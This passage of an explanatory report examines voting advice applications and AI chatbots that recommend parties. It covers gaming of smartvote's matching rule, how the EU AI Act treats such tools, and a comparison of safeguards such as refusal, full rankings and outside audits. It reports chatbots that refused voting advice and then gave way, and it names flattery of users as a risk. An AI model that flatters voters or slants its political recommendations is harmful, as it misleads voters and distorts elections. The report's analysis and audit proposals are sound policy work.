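VAA makers also have professional standards, the Lausanne Declaration, which came out of a workshop of about 30 political scientists in May 2013. It covers the questionnaire, the matching rule, usability and the ethics of running a VAA. Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues, in *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*, call it the only attempt so far to set such standards. They consider it "largely outdated", partly because of language models and chatbots, and want VAA makers and researchers to discuss a replacement.

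### What open rules failed to prevent

Publishing a matching rule also shows candidates how to exploit it. Using data from the Swiss national elections of 2019 and 2023, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, identified 11 ways to change whom smartvote recommends. They simulated the most a manipulator could gain and did not find that anyone had manipulated the recommendations.

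The method they consider most dangerous is simple: candidates answer "rather yes" instead of "yes". Smartvote codes the four answers to a policy question as 0, 25, 75 and 100 and measures straight-line distance. Suppose a voter answers four questions 100, 100, 100 and 0. A candidate who answers 100 to all four agrees with her completely on three and is 100 points away on the last. If he softens every answer to 75, he is 25 points away on three questions and 75 on the last:

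- Straight-line distance falls from 100 to √(25² + 25² + 25² + 75²) ≈ 87, so the softer answers bring him closer to her.
- City-block distance rises from 100 to 25 + 25 + 25 + 75 = 150, so they take him further away.

Mild answers avoid the large disagreements that straight-line distance penalises most. In the simulations, a party whose candidates all softened their answers tripled its share of the top recommendations on average (+207%). With city-block distance, the gain was 46%. These gains assume that only one party softens its answers. If every party did, much of the advantage would presumably disappear.

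A more calculating candidate could do better still. When a computer searched for the answers that would appeal to the most voters, the resulting imaginary candidate appeared among the top recommendations for more than half of users in almost every canton. In Zurich, Bern and St. Gallen, the search worked nearly as well with data from only 1% of voters.

The people who run a VAA have similar power. In St. Gallen, keeping only the 12 questions most favourable to the Greens would have increased the party's share of recommendations by 120%. A different matching rule could raise a party's share by up to 105%. Even without manipulation, parties that put up many candidates relative to their vote share tended to get more than their share of recommendations.

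Berdoz and colleagues propose several remedies, such as switching to city-block distance, allowing candidates to answer only "yes" or "no", and limiting how many candidates from one party a voter sees. They warn that nobody has thoroughly tested these changes, which could do unintended harm. Politools, the non-profit behind smartvote, was reviewing some of them.

Smartvote's openness allowed outsiders to find and measure these weaknesses and suggest fixes well before the next national election in 2027. Campaigns that write material for chatbots are trying something similar to what candidates do when they soften their Smartvote answers, but nobody outside the AI companies can calculate how much this helps them.

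### Which checks a chatbot could adopt

Some of the checks on VAAs would be easy to apply to chatbots. A developer could have its chatbot take party positions from a database that the parties had reviewed, and could publish the chatbot's sources. Publishing a matching formula would be harder, because the developer would have to limit the chatbot to collecting the voter's opinions and have ordinary software do the matching.

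The Dutch data protection authority drew a similar line when it warned voters about chatbots. According to Security Management, it said that VAA results rest on transparent, checkable readings of party programmes, while chatbots' advice rests on training data that nobody can verify. The authority also wrote that StemWijzer and Kieskompas do not give voting advice, only information about which parties fit the user's preferences. In its 2019 letter, bpb likewise called Wahl-O-Mat an information tool and not a voting aid. A user who sees one party at the top of a list may not notice the difference between information and advice, and EU regulators have not adopted that distinction for AI.

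Parties would also want a say in any such arrangement, since a chatbot inside a VAA would explain their positions in words they had not written. Van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht have begun to study politicians' views on adding AI to VAAs, in an article in the collection that Garzia and colleagues edited.

### EU law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems, which include those meant to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Providers must assess and reduce the risks these systems pose to fundamental rights, and make sure that the systems work accurately and that people can oversee them.

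The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explains how the Commission would apply this to voting advice:

| Tool | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| VAA with a fixed questionnaire and scoring rule | Outside the Act, because it is not an AI system |
| AI system designed to match voters with parties or candidates | High-risk |
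| Campaign chatbot that tries to win votes | High-risk |
| General chatbot that declines to give voting advice, or provides only neutral facts about elections | Not high-risk |
| General chatbot that names a party when a voter asks | Unclear |

The last row covers most of the AI advisors discussed so far. Coverage depends on the purpose the provider intends, whether or not the system changes any votes. A company could therefore argue that it built its chatbot for general use, not to influence elections. But the draft exempts general chatbots that have "sufficient safeguards" against such use, which implies that those without them may not be exempt.

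The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a Brussels-based network, reads it that way. Its paper *Intentionality Unlocked* concludes that the Commission could treat a chatbot without such a safeguard as a voting advice tool. EPD welcomes this but finds the rule "somewhat buried in the drafting", and asks the Commission to specify which safeguards would be enough. This detail matters because most of the chatbots in NPR's test first refused and then gave way, and the draft doesn't specify how often a refusal has to hold.

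The draft also makes refusal the safest choice for a company. A chatbot that ranked all the parties and explained its reasons would be easier to check than one that named a single party, but both would recommend parties based on the voter's views. Even a VAA with a fixed formula might lose its exemption by adding a chatbot to explain the statements, because the Commission wants to judge linked components by their combined effect. It is unclear whether that principle applies to a tool in which only the chatbot is AI.

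None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. France will hold its presidential election before then, in spring 2027. EPD expects the Commission to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, although *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there is no formal timetable. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

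The Act's transparency duties, meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). They will probably do little to reduce AI's influence, because people who open ChatGPT already know it is an AI, and Chen and colleagues found a chatbot equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or an AI.

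A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. The Commission published guidelines on this in 2024 and opened a consultation on an update in November 2026, focused on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). These rules could apply to a chatbot built into a very large search engine before the high-risk duties begin. They would cover a stand-alone chatbot only if it qualified as one of these services itself, which depends partly on how many people in the EU use it.

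### What AI companies allow

For now, company policy matters more than law. After the 2024 US election, OpenAI wrote that it had worked to keep ChatGPT from recommending candidates even when people explicitly asked it to. Google also began restricting Gemini's answers about elections in 2024.

The NPR test gives a better idea of current practice, since only Gemini never listed candidates. Anthropic's view is that Claude was responding to criteria in the prompts, which would make listing the candidates who meet a voter's criteria different from recommending one. That distinction may not help much in Europe, because the Commission's draft describes an AI-based voting advice application as matching candidates to a voter's views.

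A company can also change its policy at any time, even during a campaign, and no party has a right to a hearing first, whereas Volt could go to court.

### Five safeguards compared

Regulators and companies have several options besides refusal. The table assesses how well five of them address the risks of directional bias, flattery and growing dependence. No study has compared the five, so the assessments are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

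| Safeguard | Directional bias | Flattery | Dependence | Cost to voters who need help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to recommend | Stops biased recommendations but not slanted information | Stops flattering recommendations only | Reduces it | They get no match |
| Full ranking with reasons | Makes errors easier to notice | Reduces it if only policy answers count | Reduces it if people read the reasons | More time and reading |
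| Passing users to a VAA | Replaces the chatbot's lean with a public rule | Removes it from the match | Shifts some of it to another tool | No help where there is no VAA |
| Publishing test results | Reduces it if the company fixes what it finds | Same | Little effect | None directly |
| Outside audits | Same, with less room to choose flattering tests | Same | Can detect it only by following users for years | None directly |

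**Refusal** prevents only the voting recommendation. A voter who is refused one can still ask the chatbot about rents or asylum, and the experiments on framing suggest that accurate answers can change her views. The Commission's exemption for "neutral, factual" information works only if someone can tell when information is neutral. Refusal that users can get around may be worse than none, because only people who know how to rephrase a question get advice.

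**A full ranking** gives users some protection against small errors. If a chatbot wrongly puts the AfD two points ahead of the CDU/CSU, a conservative who sees both scores can tell the parties were close. But EuroMPmatch showed users percentages for every party, and the party ranked first still attracted extra votes. The reasons given for the ranking also need to come from the calculation, not from a model that writes them afterwards.

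**Passing users to a VAA** is the easiest option to introduce in the Netherlands or Germany, where a well-known tool already exists. The chatbot could still explain unfamiliar terms. But a VAA may not cover a voter's question about her local hospital, and many local elections have no VAA. How well this works also depends on who runs the official tool. In a country whose government controls the broadcasters, a foreign chatbot might be the more neutral advisor.

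Published tests of AI advisors would mainly help parties and journalists, since few voters would read a technical report. To be useful, the results would need to include each party's share of recommendations and the benchmark those shares are compared with. A general score for political even-handedness is not enough, because a model's answers to policy questions poorly predict which parties it recommends.

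**Outside audits** need not be expensive. Suppose an auditor gives a chatbot the views of 1,000 test voters who are representative of the electorate, and it recommends one party to 30% of them. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.028, or about 3 percentage points

That is precise enough to reveal a lean of 10 points. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 8,000 test voters, which is still feasible with software. The auditor could then add a party loyalty to each test voter and repeat the test to look for flattery.

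It is harder to keep the result up to date after the company changes the chatbot. A regulator could require companies to repeat the test after each major update, or to keep the part that handles elections unchanged during a campaign. Keeping that part unchanged would also preserve its mistakes, so companies would need a way to correct errors publicly, as VAA makers can. Test voters also lack the months of personal conversations that a chatbot may draw on when it advises a real user.

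### The case against restriction

Restrictions on AI advice could hurt the people it might help most, because a rule that prevents all bad recommendations also prevents the good ones. By Atkinson and Saproza's figures, if Gemini refused to advise 100 voters who would have followed it, about 12 would avoid a worse match and more than 50 would miss a better one. Those least interested in politics would probably lose most. The balance may be less favourable to AI advice than these figures suggest, because the test covered only three issues.

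Well-informed voters would lose little, because they can read party platforms and many already use voting advice applications (VAAs). Someone who would never look for a VAA may vote for the name she recognises or stay at home.

That is also why restricting chatbots could protect established parties. These parties have famous leaders and money for advertising, while a new party depends more on voters discovering that they agree with it. Volt made a similar argument about Wahl-O-Mat. If chatbots may provide only neutral background or links to official websites, voters must already know which parties to ask about.

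Current chatbots are a weak example of this benefit, however, because they tend to leave out small parties such as BSW. Requiring chatbots to include every party on the ballot might help a small party more than leaving them free to recommend any party.

The evidence on harm does not clearly support a ban either. At present levels of use, the likely net shift from a biased advisor is a small fraction of a percentage point, and nobody has shown that voters become dependent on AI advice. Someone worried about the worst case can answer that regulators would struggle to reverse such a habit once most voters had it, and that researchers may take years to detect it. It is a political judgement how much certain benefit to give up for protection against an uncertain harm.

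Evidence on what people do after a refusal would make that judgement easier. Researchers could randomly assign undecided voters to a chatbot that declines to advise them, one that ranks every party with reasons, or one that sends them to a VAA. A survey after the election could show whether those who got no advice found a good match some other way, chose a party they already knew, or did not vote.
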